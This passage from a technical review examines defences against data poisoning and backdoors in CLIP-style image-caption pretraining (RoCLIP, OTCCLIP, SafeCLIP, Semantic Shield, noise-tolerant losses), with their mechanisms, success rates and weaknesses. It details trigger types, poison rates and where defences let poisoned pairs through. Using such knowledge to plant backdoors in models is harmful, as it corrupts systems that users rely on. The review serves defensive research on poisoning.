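More frequent re-pairing also lowers zero-shot accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ordinary CLIP trained on a million pairs reached 34.9%, while RoCLIP reached 30.1% with K = 3 and 21.3% with K = 2, the setting that Yang and colleagues used against heavier poisoning. The heavier poisoning may account for some of the drop between K = 3 and K = 2. But linear-probe accuracy with K = 2 was 69.7%, almost the same as ordinary CLIP's 70.5%, so the image encoder remained useful but was less well aligned with captions, as one would expect from mismatched captions.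 Ishmam and Thomas also report that RoCLIP does worse on clean data than their own method, with scores of 58.74 and 74.22.

### Matching patches with words

Better matches should therefore do less harm to clean pairs, and perhaps improve the defence too. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* keeps RoCLIP's queue but changes how images are compared with captions. Its method, OTCCLIP, compares vectors for small regions of the image, called patches, with vectors for individual words or parts of words, instead of comparing one vector for the whole image with one for the whole caption.

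The OTCCLIP paper gives the example of a poisoned photo captioned "a photo of dirty wool". Whole-image matching retrieves "white car driving on city road", which mentions the car but leaves out the person. OTCCLIP's finer comparison retrieves "model returns to car after leaving gym", which is correct. Both captions break the photo's link with wool, so in this example the finer comparison improves what the model learns from the photo more than it improves the defence.

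Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving goods from suppliers to customers as cheaply as possible. Here the patches are the suppliers and the words are the customers. Each of n patches has 1/n of the goods to send, each of m words must receive 1/m, and sending goods from a patch to a word costs less the more similar they are. If $S_{uv}$ is the similarity between patch $u$ and word $v$, and $T_{uv}$ the amount that moves between them, the cost of matching the image with the caption is

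$$M = \min_{T}\sum_{u,v} T_{uv}\,(1 - S_{uv}), \qquad \sum_v T_{uv} = \tfrac{1}{n},\quad \sum_u T_{uv} = \tfrac{1}{m},\quad T_{uv}\ge 0$$

The program retrieves the pool caption with the highest score $1 - M$.

Consider an image with two patches, one showing a woman and the other a car. Two captions are in the pool, and for simplicity each has two words that count: "woman" and "car" in one, "car" and "road" in the other. Invented similarities might be:

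| | "woman" | "car" | "road" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with the woman | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Patch with the car | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Each patch has half of the goods. For the woman-and-car caption, the lowest-cost plan sends the goods from the woman's patch to "woman" at a cost of 0.3 and those from the car's patch to "car" at 0.2. The total cost is ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.25, which gives a score of 0.75. The opposite plan would have a total cost of 0.85. For the car-and-road caption, the best plan sends the goods from the car's patch to "car" and those from the woman's patch to "road", for a total cost of 0.45 and a score of 0.55. This score is lower because the goods from the woman's patch must go somewhere, and neither word is a good match for it.

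Suppose that the whole-image and whole-caption vectors are averages of these parts. If we ignore the rescaling to length one, each caption's similarity to the image is the average of its four numbers, which is 0.45 for woman and car and 0.475 for car and road. The car-and-road caption scores slightly higher because both of its words fit the car fairly well, which offsets their poor fit to the woman. A real encoder can do better than a plain average, but it still has to represent the whole image with one vector.

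Solving the transport problem exactly would be slow, because a batch of 256 images and OTCCLIP's pool of 10,000 captions give 2.56 million such problems in every re-pairing step. OTCCLIP instead uses the Sinkhorn method, which adds $\lambda\sum_{u,v} T_{uv}\log T_{uv}$ to the quantity being minimised. This term favours plans that spread the goods out, and it gives the solution a simple form. The method starts with a table whose entries are $\exp(-(1-S_{uv})/\lambda)$, then alternately rescales the rows and columns until each has the right total. The published algorithm runs 100 rounds.

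A smaller $\lambda$ brings the answer closer to the exact one. For the woman-and-car caption, 99.8% of each patch's goods go to the right word when $\lambda = 0.1$, compared with 77% when $\lambda = 0.5$.

Earlier work had already used optimal transport in CLIP training. Li and colleagues mention OTTER, which uses it to find partial matches between images and captions in noisy data. OTCCLIP instead applies it to the parts of a single image and a single caption.

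### Two alignment losses

OTCCLIP's published algorithm re-pairs images with captions in every second pass and applies the contrastive loss to the new pairs. Because some matches will still be wrong, it adds two more losses based on optimal transport.

The first loss term aligns patches with words. It is the matching cost $M$ summed over the batch, so training lowers it by making each patch more similar to the words it is matched with. Suitable combinations of patch and word are meant to carry most of the weight, and unsuitable ones to do little harm.

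That protection is only partial. The derivative of $M$ with respect to the similarity $S_{uv}$ is $-T_{uv}$, and the entries of $T$ sum to 1, so each pair gets the same total pull, however badly it fits. This is an improvement on the contrastive loss, which pulls hardest on the worst-fitting pairs, but it still pulls poisoned pairs together. If a deer photo comes with a truck caption, $T$ must still match every patch to some word in that caption. The algorithm also applies this loss in the ordinary passes, when poisoned images are again paired with their false captions.

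The second loss compares an image's patches with one another, and a caption's words with one another. It never compares an image with a caption, so a false caption can't affect it directly. It is meant to preserve relationships that the first loss might blur, such as the positions of several tyres on one car. As printed, however, the formula matches a set of patches to itself. If the vectors have length one, the optimal plan leaves every patch where it is, with zero transport distance, so there is nothing to learn. Any effect would have to come from the Sinkhorn algorithm, which spreads each patch's weight across other patches, or from details of the implementation.

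The OTCCLIP paper tests each part by removing it. The figures below match its results for a million pairs from CC3M.

| Version | Targeted poisoning success | CIFAR-10 zero-shot | ImageNet zero-shot | CIFAR-10 linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full OTCCLIP | 0% | 41.9% | 10.5% | 79.2% |
| Ordinary matching instead of optimal transport | 12.5% | 36.5% | 8.6% | 75.0% |
| Without the patch-to-word loss | 0% | 39.6% | 9.7% | 76.5% |
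| Without the loss within images and captions | 0% | 40.2% | 10.6% | 78.1% |
| Without the contrastive loss | 25% | 32.7% | 7.4% | 72.1% |

The rise from 0% to 12.5% with ordinary matching is the main evidence that optimal transport strengthens the defence. The paper's rates for targeted poisoning are all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests 16 target photos, so this is again a difference of about two photos. There is stronger evidence that optimal transport finds better captions for clean images, because ordinary matching did worse on all three zero-shot benchmarks and all three linear probes, including a loss of 5.4 percentage points in zero-shot classification of CIFAR-10.

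It is also hard to tell which part of OTCCLIP provides the protection. In the same paper's comparison on a million pairs, RoCLIP let through 56.25% of targeted attacks. OTCCLIP with ordinary matching, which is roughly RoCLIP plus the two alignment losses, let through 12.5%, so those losses may provide much of the protection. Yet removing either one from the full method left the success rate at 0%. The parts may be able to compensate for one another's removal, or the two methods may have run with different settings. The ablation does not include ordinary CLIP with augmentation, which came close to matching the full defence in RoCLIP's own experiment.

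## How does withholding or reducing the image-caption loss work?

RoCLIP and OTCCLIP still train the model to match poisoned images with their false captions in the passes between re-pairings. SafeCLIP is meant to avoid this by withholding the image-caption loss from pairs that match poorly. Semantic Shield and a group of losses designed for noisy captions are milder, since they keep the loss for every pair but give less weight to pairs that match poorly.

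### How SafeCLIP sorts the pairs

Yang and colleagues begin SafeCLIP's training with five passes over the data in which the two encoders train apart, the image encoder on images and the text encoder on captions. For image $i$, the single-modality contrastive loss is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(\langle NN(z_i), z_i^+\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle NN(z_i), z_k^+\rangle/\tau)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the image's vector and $z_i^+$ is the vector of an augmented copy. $NN(z_i)$ is the most similar vector in a pool of image vectors from earlier batches. Training moves the augmented copy's vector towards this neighbour and the vectors of the other images in the batch away from it. Captions get the same loss with their own pool.

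Most losses of this kind compare two augmented copies of the same image. Yang and colleagues instead pair each image with its nearest neighbour in a pool of other images. They do this because poisoned images, which are copies of one photo or share a trigger, look so alike that they would otherwise form a tight cluster. A poisoned cat photo paired with a different cat photo ends up among the ordinary cat photos. This works only if the pool rarely contains another copy of the same photo. When copies of one photo make up 0.05% of the dataset, a random pool of 2,000 images contains one copy on average.

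After the warm-up, photos of cats lie close together and so do captions about cats, but nothing connects the two groups. The program then makes one pass over all the pairs, including the poisoned ones, with the ordinary contrastive loss and a learning rate of 0.000005 instead of 0.0005. Thousands of clean pairs pull the cat photos as a group towards the cat captions. A poisoned cat photo moves with its group, so its similarity with a caption about planes should stay low.

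The program then computes the similarity within every pair and fits a two-component Gaussian mixture to the results. This means it assumes that the similarities come from two overlapping bell curves, and it looks for the means, widths and sizes that best explain the data. For a pair with similarity $s_i$, the probability of belonging to the curve with the higher mean is

$$p_i = \frac{\pi_H\,\mathcal{N}(s_i;\mu_H,\sigma_H^2)}{\pi_H\,\mathcal{N}(s_i;\mu_H,\sigma_H^2)+\pi_L\,\mathcal{N}(s_i;\mu_L,\sigma_L^2)}$$

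where $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of a bell curve with the given mean and variance at $s_i$, and $\pi_H$ and $\pi_L$ are the shares of pairs that the mixture assigns to the higher and lower curves. Pairs with $p_i$ above 0.9 form the safe set, and all others form the risky set.

If the higher curve has a mean of 0.5 and holds 40% of the pairs, the lower one has a mean of 0.2 and holds 60%, and both have a standard deviation of 0.1, then a threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a similarity of about 0.44, and a threshold of 0.5 to about 0.36. With this method, nobody has to guess the right fixed similarity cut-off for a new dataset.

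The mixture does not use any information about which pairs are poisoned, and most of the pairs it rejects are clean. On CC1M, a random sample of one million pairs from CC3M, the safe set at first held only 11.4% of the data. With 500 poisoned pairs in the dataset, SafeCLIP initially withheld the image-caption loss from more than 1,700 clean pairs for every poisoned one.

### How the safe set grows

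In the main part of training, the safe pairs get the image-caption loss, with augmentation, and the images and captions in the risky set get the single-modality loss. After each pass, the program rescores and ranks the pairs, then enlarges the safe set by 1% of the dataset. After 48 passes on CC1M, the safe set should therefore contain a little over half of the data. Yang and colleagues also report a 64-pass run in which the safe set reached 80%, slightly more than growth of one percentage point per pass would give.

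The single-modality loss does not protect a model by itself. Applying it alongside the ordinary image-caption loss on poisoned data, as CleanCLIP would if used during pretraining, can raise the attack success rate. Yang and colleagues explain that the single-modality loss clusters the triggered images, which makes it easier for the image-caption loss to link them to the attacker's captions. SafeCLIP depends on applying the two losses to different pairs.

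A poisoned pair that enters the safe set may drop out at the next ranking, and Yang and colleagues expect this as the encoders improve. But the pair could also stay in, because a pass with the image-caption loss pulls the image and its false caption closer together, which improves the pair's rank. The outcome probably depends on how many pairs from the same attack enter together.

To save time in their experiments, Yang and colleagues re-scored only the 30% of the dataset that ranked highest in the previous pass. On CC1M, the safe set would outgrow that share after about 19 passes, and they do not explain what the program does then.

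The method adds a modest amount of training time, which Yang and colleagues put at 29.84%. A warm-up pass takes as long as an ordinary one, fitting the mixture takes about a third as long, and each re-scoring takes a tenth as long. The 29.84% figure matches a run with 32 main passes. With 48, the increase would be about 23%.

### What each step contributes

The warm-up has two settings, the number of single-modality passes and the number of passes with the image-caption loss at the low learning rate. Yang and colleagues varied both at a poison rate of 0.05% and counted the poisoned pairs that reached the first safe set.

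| Single-modality passes | Low-rate image-caption passes | Share of poisoned pairs in the safe set |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 12.28% |
| 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.09% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 2 | 6.8% |

The 12.28% figure is about what chance would give. If the safe set holds some 11% of the data and the similarities carry no information, it should also hold about 11% of the poisoned pairs. So the single-modality passes keep out poison no better than chance until one image-caption pass has connected the encoders. After that, even one single-modality pass keeps 99% of the poison out of the safe set.

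The evidence is mixed on whether the timing is delicate. A second image-caption pass undoes most of the benefit, but when Yang and colleagues raised the learning rate of the single pass tenfold, to 0.00005, targeted poisoning still failed completely on all three datasets they tried. One pass at ten times the rate should connect images and captions more strongly than two passes at the low rate. Either the later rankings remove poisoned pairs that got in at the start, or 16 target photos per dataset are too few to reveal the harm. I find the tolerance for higher learning rates encouraging but unproven.

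Further experiments tested two parts of the method by removing them and measuring the success of targeted poisoning at the end of training. They used CC1M and two smaller datasets, COCO (80,000 captioned images) and Visual Genome.

| Version | CC1M | COCO | Visual Genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SafeCLIP | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No single-modality loss on the risky set | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Single-modality loss without neighbours | 12.5% | 25% | 25% |

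With 16 target photos, 12.5% is two photos and 25% is four, so no single entry is strong evidence. The entries are more convincing together, because removing either part let some attacks through on every dataset. In total, six of 48 attacks succeeded without the single-modality loss and ten of 48 without neighbours, compared with none against the full method. The 48 attempts are not quite independent if Yang and colleagues used the same 16 photos each time. Most of the protection remained after either removal, so it must come mainly from the first sorting, the withheld loss and the augmentation.

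### How many poisoned pairs get through?

A lower threshold for the mixture gives the model more data and lets in more poison. Yang and colleagues report the "total poison ratio of the safe set" at several thresholds, but the ratio's denominator is unclear, so the table converts it into a number of poisoned pairs under both possible readings. At a poison rate of 0.05%, CC1M contains 500 poisoned pairs and COCO contains 40.

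| Dataset and threshold | Safe set, share of data | Reported poison ratio | Pairs, if a share of the whole dataset | Pairs, if a share of the safe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC1M, 0.9 | 11.4% | 0.000375% | 3.75 | 0.4 |
| CC1M, 0.7 | 29.0% | 0.00313% | 31 | 9 |
| CC1M, 0.5 | 45.2% | 0.00625% | 62.5 | 28 |
| COCO, 0.9 | 10.3% | 0.0025% | 2 | 0.2 |
| COCO, 0.7 | 42.3% | 0.0113% | 9 | 4 |
| COCO, 0.5 | 62.7% | 0.0213% | 17 | 11 |

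The COCO figures seem to be shares of the whole dataset, because they then come to almost exactly 2, 9 and 17 pairs. The CC1M figure at 0.9 seems to be a share of the safe set, because it then comes to 0.43 of a pair out of 500, or 0.09%, matching the figure in the warm-up experiment. Nobody can plant a fraction of a pair, so the CC1M figures are probably averages over several attacks. The COCO and CC1M experiments may have used different denominators.

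The difference matters most for COCO. A randomly chosen safe set with 10.3% of the data would contain about four of the 40 poisoned pairs. If the true number is two, the sorting let in only about half as many as chance would, and something else must explain why the attacks failed there.

Raising the threshold to 0.95 removed all the poison but left only 5.8% of CC1M, 0.7% of COCO, and almost none of Visual Genome for training. Yang and colleagues chose 0.9 as a compromise and used it for every dataset.

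They also sorted subsets of different sizes at the same poison rate. The reported ratio fell from 0.00176% with 100,000 pairs to 0.000375% with a million, and they take this as a sign that the defence suits large datasets. But it rose to 0.000606% with the full 3 million. The number of remaining poisoned pairs grew at every step. It went from about 2 to 4 to 18 if the ratio is a share of the whole dataset, or from about 0.1 to 0.4 to 3 if it is a share of the safe set.

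Carlini and Terzis sometimes succeeded with only three poisoned pairs in a dataset of that size, so leaving 3 or 18 is not obviously harmless. SafeCLIP's later steps must provide some of the protection, by augmenting the pairs and ranking them again before the model has trained on them many times. If the number of poisoned pairs matters more than their share, it would be important to know how the number left over grows in datasets larger than 3 million pairs.

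### Semantic Shield checks the parts of a picture

SafeCLIP evaluates a pair by a single similarity between the whole image and the whole caption. Semantic Shield, by Ishmam and Thomas, checks whether parts of the image show what the caption implies. It works in four steps.

1. Vicuna, an open language model, lists visual features that should appear if the caption is true. For a dog running in a park these might be paws, sharp nails, fur and trees. Ishmam and Thomas call them knowledge elements. Vicuna produces 25 for each caption, or for each object category where the dataset has categories, and the program keeps the five that best match the image.

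2. The image encoder divides each picture into patches and gives each patch a vector. An extra loss raises the similarity between the patches and the best-matching feature of the image's own caption. For other captions, it lowers the similarity with the worst-matching feature only. This way, a cat photo doesn't lose its link with fur just because fur is also on the list for dogs.

3. The encoder combines the patches into one vector for the whole image, using attention weights that set how much each patch counts. Another loss penalises attention to patches that match none of the features. A trigger square looks like neither a paw nor a tree, so it should have little effect on the image's vector. It also covers a different part of the subject in each poisoned picture, so the model has no consistent feature to link it with.

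4. The program multiplies each pair's contrastive loss by a weight, which is meant to be low if the patches match the features poorly.

The weight in the published formula does not quite do this. If $\omega_i^c$ is the score for how well the patches of image $i$ match the features of category $c$, the weight is $\lambda_i = \max_c \omega_i^c$, the highest score over all categories. A clear photo of a dog would score highly on the features of dogs and keep a high weight even with a caption about boats. The weight should use the score for the caption's own features, and perhaps the code does. (The formula for the weighted loss also lacks a logarithm in one half, so misprints are likely.)

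Keeping only the five features that best match the image also weakens the defence, because it can make the mismatch between image and caption look smaller than it is. If the dog in a poisoned pair is standing by a lake, the program may keep "water" from the list for boats and drop "sails" and "propeller".

### How well does Semantic Shield work?

Ishmam and Thomas trained on COCO and Flickr30k, two small sets of captioned photos, for 30 passes with batches of 128. Their image encoder had already been trained to classify images from ImageNet-21k, a large labelled collection, and from the standard ImageNet. This makes the defender's task much easier, because the encoder can recognise a dog before it trains on any poisoned pair, whereas SafeCLIP has to develop that ability during its warm-up.

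For backdoors, they poisoned 0.01% of the training data, then added the trigger to 100 test images and had the model retrieve the most similar captions for each. The attack succeeds if a caption about the attacker's class is among the top 1, 5 or 10. One trigger was a visible patch. The other two, BPP and WaNet, change the whole image too subtly for people to notice easily. The table shows their success rates on COCO.

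| Training | Patch, top 1 | Patch, top 10 | BPP, top 1 | BPP, top 10 | WaNet, top 1 | WaNet, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90.66% | 95.43% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Feature loss | 9.0% | 21.90% | 25.39% | 50.12% | 12.21% | 88.38% |
| Attention loss | 4.20% | 6.01% | 0% | 36.21% | 0% | 7.20% |
| Attention loss and weight | 0.9% | 1.57% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The attention loss provides most of the protection by the stricter top-1 measure. The weight mainly removes the remaining attack successes that appear only when lower-ranked results are counted, such as the 36.21% for BPP. Ishmam and Thomas did not test the weight without the attention loss, so it is hard to say how well reducing the image-caption loss would work alone.

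Semantic Shield was tested against an attack on a whole class, which differs from targeted poisoning as defined earlier. Many photos of dogs were paired with captions about boats, and the model was then tested on new photos of dogs. With 0.24% of COCO poisoned, an undefended model retrieved a boat caption in its top 10 for 82% of the dog photos, and Semantic Shield reduced this to 2.54%. A harder test also paired photos of trains with captions about zebras and poisoned 0.52% of the data. The rate for dogs was then 99.56% without a defence, 69.42% with the attention loss, and 6.45% with both the attention loss and the weight, which is the best evidence that the weight is useful. The results don't show whether Semantic Shield protects a single chosen photo.

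The defence reduced accuracy only slightly in most tests. Accuracy here is how often the right match was among the top 10 results when the model retrieved images for a caption or captions for an image. On COCO, models with the full defence were at most about 3 percentage points below a model trained on clean data. The largest drop was on Flickr30k with two poisoned classes, where caption retrieval fell from 68.37% to 62.12%.

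Some of the printed numbers cannot be right as described. With 100 test images, a success rate of 90.66% is impossible unless it is an average over several runs, and one entry of 0.04% would need at least 25 runs. For a rival defence on Flickr30k, the table lists 4.67% for the top 1 and 2.21% for the top 5, but the top-5 rate cannot be lower because every caption in the top 1 is also in the top 5. Such errors are too small to explain the drop from 90% or more to almost nothing, but they make differences of a few points between versions unreliable.

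The number of poisoned pairs is uncertain too. Ishmam and Thomas also attacked undefended models at a poison rate of 0.001%, and the attack still succeeded most of the time. If COCO has 80,000 pairs, that rate would poison less than one pair. They probably counted each image once for each of its five captions, which would give 400,000 pairs, with 4 poisoned at 0.001% and 40 at 0.01%.

When Ishmam and Thomas tested Semantic Shield, the backdoors' success rate fell steadily between the tenth and thirtieth epochs. Apparently the model first learned part of the backdoor, then lost it as the patches became better aligned with the features. This fits poorly with SafeCLIP's premise that poison must be kept out from the beginning. RoCLIP, by contrast, became easier to poison with longer training. Semantic Shield's pretrained encoder may explain the difference, and training Semantic Shield from scratch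 on web data would show whether it does.

Semantic Shield also gives attackers a new target, the language model that reads the captions. Anyone on the web could have written those captions, and Ishmam and Thomas acknowledge that one could be designed to mislead the model.

### Losses built for noisy captions

Accidental mismatches between images and captions are far more common than planted ones. At least 3% of the pairs in CC3M are unrelated images and captions, according to *Unlearning the Noisy Correspondence Makes CLIP More Robust*. That is about 90,000 pairs, or sixty times as many as an attacker plants at a poison rate of 0.05%. Researchers call this problem noisy correspondence and have developed many training methods for it, some of which directly limit how strongly training pulls a poorly matched image and caption together.

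One example is RINCE, the modified contrastive loss that Chuang and colleagues proposed:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{e^{q s_+/\tau}}{q} + \frac{\left(\lambda\sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}\right)^q}{q}$$

where $s_+$ is the similarity within the pair, the sum runs over all the candidates in the batch, and $q$ and $\lambda$ are settings between 0 and 1. Differentiating with respect to $s_+$ gives a pull of

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\,e^{q s_+/\tau}\left(1-\lambda^q p^{\,1-q}\right)$$

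with $p$ again the probability that the model gives to the image's own caption. The exponential factor produces the preference for well-fitting pairs described earlier, and it grows stronger as $q$ rises.

If a clean pair has a similarity of 0.3 and a probability of 0.9, and a poisoned pair has a similarity of 0.1 and a probability of 0.01, the ordinary loss pulls about ten times as hard on the poisoned pair as on the clean one. With a temperature of 0.07 and Chuang and colleagues' usual $\lambda$ of 0.01, setting $q$ to 0.1 reduces that ratio to 1.7. At $q = 0.5$, the loss pulls almost four times as hard on the clean pair as on the poisoned one.

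The same factor becomes harmful if the model has already begun to learn the poison. Suppose the poisoned pair has reached a similarity of 0.4 and a probability of 0.5. At $q = 0.5$ it gets about twice the pull of the clean pair, whereas the ordinary loss would have started to pull on it less. A loss like this should therefore help against poisoned pairs that lag behind clean ones early in training, but it could strengthen a backdoor that the model learns faster than ordinary concepts.

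Another approach is to train mainly on which captions do not match an image. In *Cross-modal Active Complementary Learning with Self-refining Correspondence*, Qin, Sun and colleagues (2023) give each pair a label between 0 and 1 for how well its image and caption seem to match. They weight the ordinary loss by this label and add a second loss that lowers the probabilities of all the other captions. For a pair with a label of 0, the second loss is roughly $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the pair's own caption, so its pull is about $p(1-p)/\tau$ before any scaling. When $p$ is 0.01, that is a hundredth of the ordinary pull.

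The labels come from the model's own matching probabilities, averaged over past passes. Qin and colleagues restart training from scratch several times, carrying over only the labels, to clear the errors the network has memorised. This seems risky with deliberate poison, because if the model learns a poisoned pair in the first round, the pair gets a high label and the next round treats it as reliable.

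Other work on noisy captions uses much the same techniques as the poisoning defences. *REPAIR* (2024) replaces the image or the caption of a badly mismatched pair with a better match from memory, which resembles RoCLIP's re-pairing. *Robust Remote Sensing Image-Text Retrieval with Noisy Correspondence* (2026) sorts satellite images and their captions into clean, ambiguous and noisy pairs and trains from easy to hard, much as SafeCLIP enlarges its safe set. *Mitigating Noisy Correspondence by Geometrical Structure Consistency Learning* (2024) uses a two-component Gaussian mixture and relies on networks learning clean patterns before they memorise noise. The SafeCLIP work suggests that this premise is doubtful for poisoned pairs.

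*Diverse via bounded Agreement* (2026) stops pulling an image and its caption together once they are close enough. A poisoned pair would still get the full pull until it reached that point, which may be close enough for the attack to work.

### Would they stop a deliberate attack?

No published work seems to test these noise-tolerant methods against planted pairs. Experiments usually mismatch pairs at random. *PCSR* (2025), for example, shuffles between 20% and 80% of the captions in Flickr30k and COCO, then measures how well the model retrieves images and captions on clean test data. An attacker plants far fewer pairs, but they all reinforce the same false association. The damage is confined to one photo or one trigger, so a retrieval test on clean data would probably miss it.

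The theory behind these losses has the same gap. Qin and colleagues prove that their second loss tolerates noise when every wrong caption is equally likely, but an attacker makes particular wrong captions more likely. The result that Chuang and colleagues build on requires that each input be mislabelled less than half the time. Every planted copy of a target photo has a false caption, so that photo is mislabelled 100% of the time. The result also bounds the average error over all the data, which one misclassified photo hardly changes. Elsewhere in their analysis, Chuang and colleagues assume that false partners are drawn at random, and they leave other kinds of noise to future work.

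The RINCE experiments do include one kind of noise with a consistent direction. They trained on CIFAR-10, treating images with the same label as matching pairs, and swapped labels between similar classes such as cats and dogs. With 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy fell from 93.38% to 87.11% with the ordinary loss, but was still 91.59% with RINCE at $q = 1$. However, most of the cats still had the right label. A planted photo or trigger has no such majority of correct examples, and the model has to infer the right match from other images that resemble it.

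RINCE might still offer some protection against targeted poisoning, because the target photo resembles other photos of its class, and those have true captions. I expect it to offer less protection against backdoors. Replacing the ordinary loss with RINCE takes only a few lines of code, so it would be easy to test it against the existing attacks on a million image-caption pairs.

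## How much protection has been measured, and what does it cost in accuracy?

RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and OTCCLIP have all been tested against planted pairs, but the losses for noisy captions have not. The three methods' papers use many of the same attacks and datasets. Each method stops nearly every attack in its own paper, but often does much worse when a later paper tests it again. The papers also report different drops in accuracy for the same method.

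Semantic Shield has to stay out of the comparison, because Ishmam and Thomas measured success differently and did not run the other three defences.

### The three papers side by side

The table gives attack success rates for targeted poisoning and for a backdoor triggered by a visible patch. CC1M is again a random sample of one million pairs from CC3M.

| Attack | Whose experiment | Dataset | Poison rate | Passes | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | OTCCLIP |
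|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | RoCLIP's | CC1M | 0.005% per photo | 24 | 93.75% | 12.5% | – | – |
| Targeted | SafeCLIP's | CC1M | 0.05% | 48 (RoCLIP 24) | 93.75% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Targeted | SafeCLIP's | CC3M | 0.05% | 48 (RoCLIP 24) | 93.75% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Targeted | SafeCLIP's | COCO | 0.05% | 48 (RoCLIP 24) | 62.5% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Targeted | SafeCLIP's | Visual Genome | 0.05% | 48 (RoCLIP 24) | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% | – |
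| Targeted | OTCCLIP's | CC1M | 0.05% or 0.5% | 32 for OTCCLIP | 93.75% | 56.25% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Targeted | OTCCLIP's | COCO | 0.05% or 0.5% | 32 for OTCCLIP | 68.75% | 43.75% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Targeted | OTCCLIP's | Visual Genome | 0.05% or 0.5% | 32 for OTCCLIP | 75% | 37.5% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Patch | RoCLIP's | CC1M | 0.015% | 24 | 78% | 0% | – | – |
| Patch | SafeCLIP's | CC1M | 0.05% | 48 (RoCLIP 24) | 100% | 0% | 0% | – |
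| Patch | SafeCLIP's | CC3M | 0.05% | 48 (RoCLIP 24) | 100% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Patch | SafeCLIP's | COCO | 0.05% | 48 (RoCLIP 24) | 31% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Patch | SafeCLIP's | Visual Genome | 0.05% | 48 (RoCLIP 24) | 1.3% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Patch | OTCCLIP's | CC1M | 0.5% as stated | 32 for OTCCLIP | 93.25% | 11.72% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch | OTCCLIP's | COCO | 5% as stated | 32 for OTCCLIP | 31% | 5.63% | 0.33% | 0% |
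| Patch | OTCCLIP's | Visual Genome | 5% as stated | 32 for OTCCLIP | 6.9% | 4.33% | 0% | 0% |

Measured success rates for targeted poisoning range from 0% to 56.25% against RoCLIP and from 0% to 25% against SafeCLIP. Results also vary for subtler triggers such as Blended, a faint pattern over the whole image. Yang and colleagues measured a 2% success rate for Blended against SafeCLIP on COCO. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* reports 36.67% for the same method, trigger and dataset, and 0% for its own method, OTCCLIP.

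Some of the reported attack success rates of zero are almost no evidence of protection. In SafeCLIP's experiments on Visual Genome, the patch worked on only 1.3% of images when the model was undefended, so a defence that did nothing would also have scored close to zero.

### Why does RoCLIP's score move so much?

One cause is how often RoCLIP re-pairs images with new captions. RoCLIP's main experiment did this every third pass (K = 3). Yang and colleagues did it every second pass (K = 2) when they compared RoCLIP with SafeCLIP, because they considered a poison rate of 0.05% high. The more frequent re-pairing may be why RoCLIP's result on CC1M improved from 12.5% to 0% even though the stated poison rate went up. The improvement could also be luck, since it amounts to two photos out of 16.

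The poison rates are also hard to compare, because SafeCLIP's 0.05%, as described, could be the rate for each photo or for all of them together. RoCLIP's main experiment planted 50 pairs for each of 16 photos, which is 0.005% of the dataset per photo and 0.08% in total. SafeCLIP's 0.05% is 500 pairs on CC1M. If the 16 photos shared those pairs, each had about 31, fewer than in RoCLIP's experiment. If each photo had 500, that was ten times as many as in RoCLIP's.

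Another problem is that the OTCCLIP paper gives two rates for targeted poisoning, first 0.05% for all datasets and then, a few sentences later, 0.5%. Neither rate explains why it found RoCLIP so weak, because no targeted attack succeeded at either rate in the RoCLIP paper's own tests with K = 2. Chance is also unlikely to explain the difference. If RoCLIP had been equally strong in both papers' CC1M experiments, a gap as wide as 0 against 9 photos out of 16 would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons.

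The remaining possible explanation is the training settings. RoCLIP's protection weakens with longer training, so Yang and colleagues trained it for 24 passes and the other models for 48. OTCCLIP was trained for 32 passes. If its developers also ran RoCLIP for 32, the model trained on the poisoned data for eight extra passes. If they also kept K = 3, the last re-pairing came in pass 30, and the model then trained on the false captions for two ordinary passes before it was tested. Yang and colleagues' RoCLIP runs all ended on a re-pairing pass. Rerunning RoCLIP at 24, 30 and 32 passes would settle whether these settings are the reason, and it would take only a few hundred GPU hours.

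Baseline results also depend on who runs the baseline. Both of the later papers rank their own method first. This needn't involve bad faith, because researchers tune their own method carefully and tend to run a rival's with whatever settings are available. The SafeCLIP team had also developed RoCLIP, so they at least knew how to run it, and their figures for it are better than the other paper's.

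Visual Genome is the exception, since both later papers found that 37.5% of targeted attacks got past RoCLIP on that dataset, which makes this the most credible of RoCLIP's failures. RoCLIP may fail there because both papers built each caption by merging five descriptions of different regions of the picture. The nearest caption in a pool of such mixtures may describe the image poorly.

### What does zero out of 16 prove?

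With 16 target photos, each one is worth 6.25 percentage points. Suppose a defence really lets through a share $p$ of targeted attacks, and the 16 attempts are independent. The chance that all of them fail is $(1-p)^{16}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/16} \approx 0.17$$

A result of 0% rules out only true attack success rates above about 17%, with 95% confidence. With one successful attack the limit is 26%, and with two it is 34%, so RoCLIP's original 12.5% is compatible with a defence that fails a third of the time.

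The evidence on COCO and Visual Genome is weaker still. In SafeCLIP's experiments, even with no defence, the attack worked on only 10 of the 16 photos. No attack succeeded against the defence, but if those ten were the only attacks it had to stop, we can rule out only a failure rate above 26%, at 95% confidence.

SafeCLIP stopped all 64 attempts across its own four datasets, so pooling them would lower the limit to 4.6%. But the target photos all came from the same validation set and may have been the same 16 each time. The photos in each experiment also seem to share a single training run, as they did in RoCLIP's experiments to save compute. If a defence works well in some runs and badly in others, the true uncertainty is larger than these limits imply.

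It is also uncertain whether OTCCLIP protects better than SafeCLIP. Across the three datasets in the OTCCLIP paper, six of 48 attacks got past SafeCLIP and one of 48 got past OTCCLIP. Two equally good defences would differ by at least that much by chance about 11% of the time.

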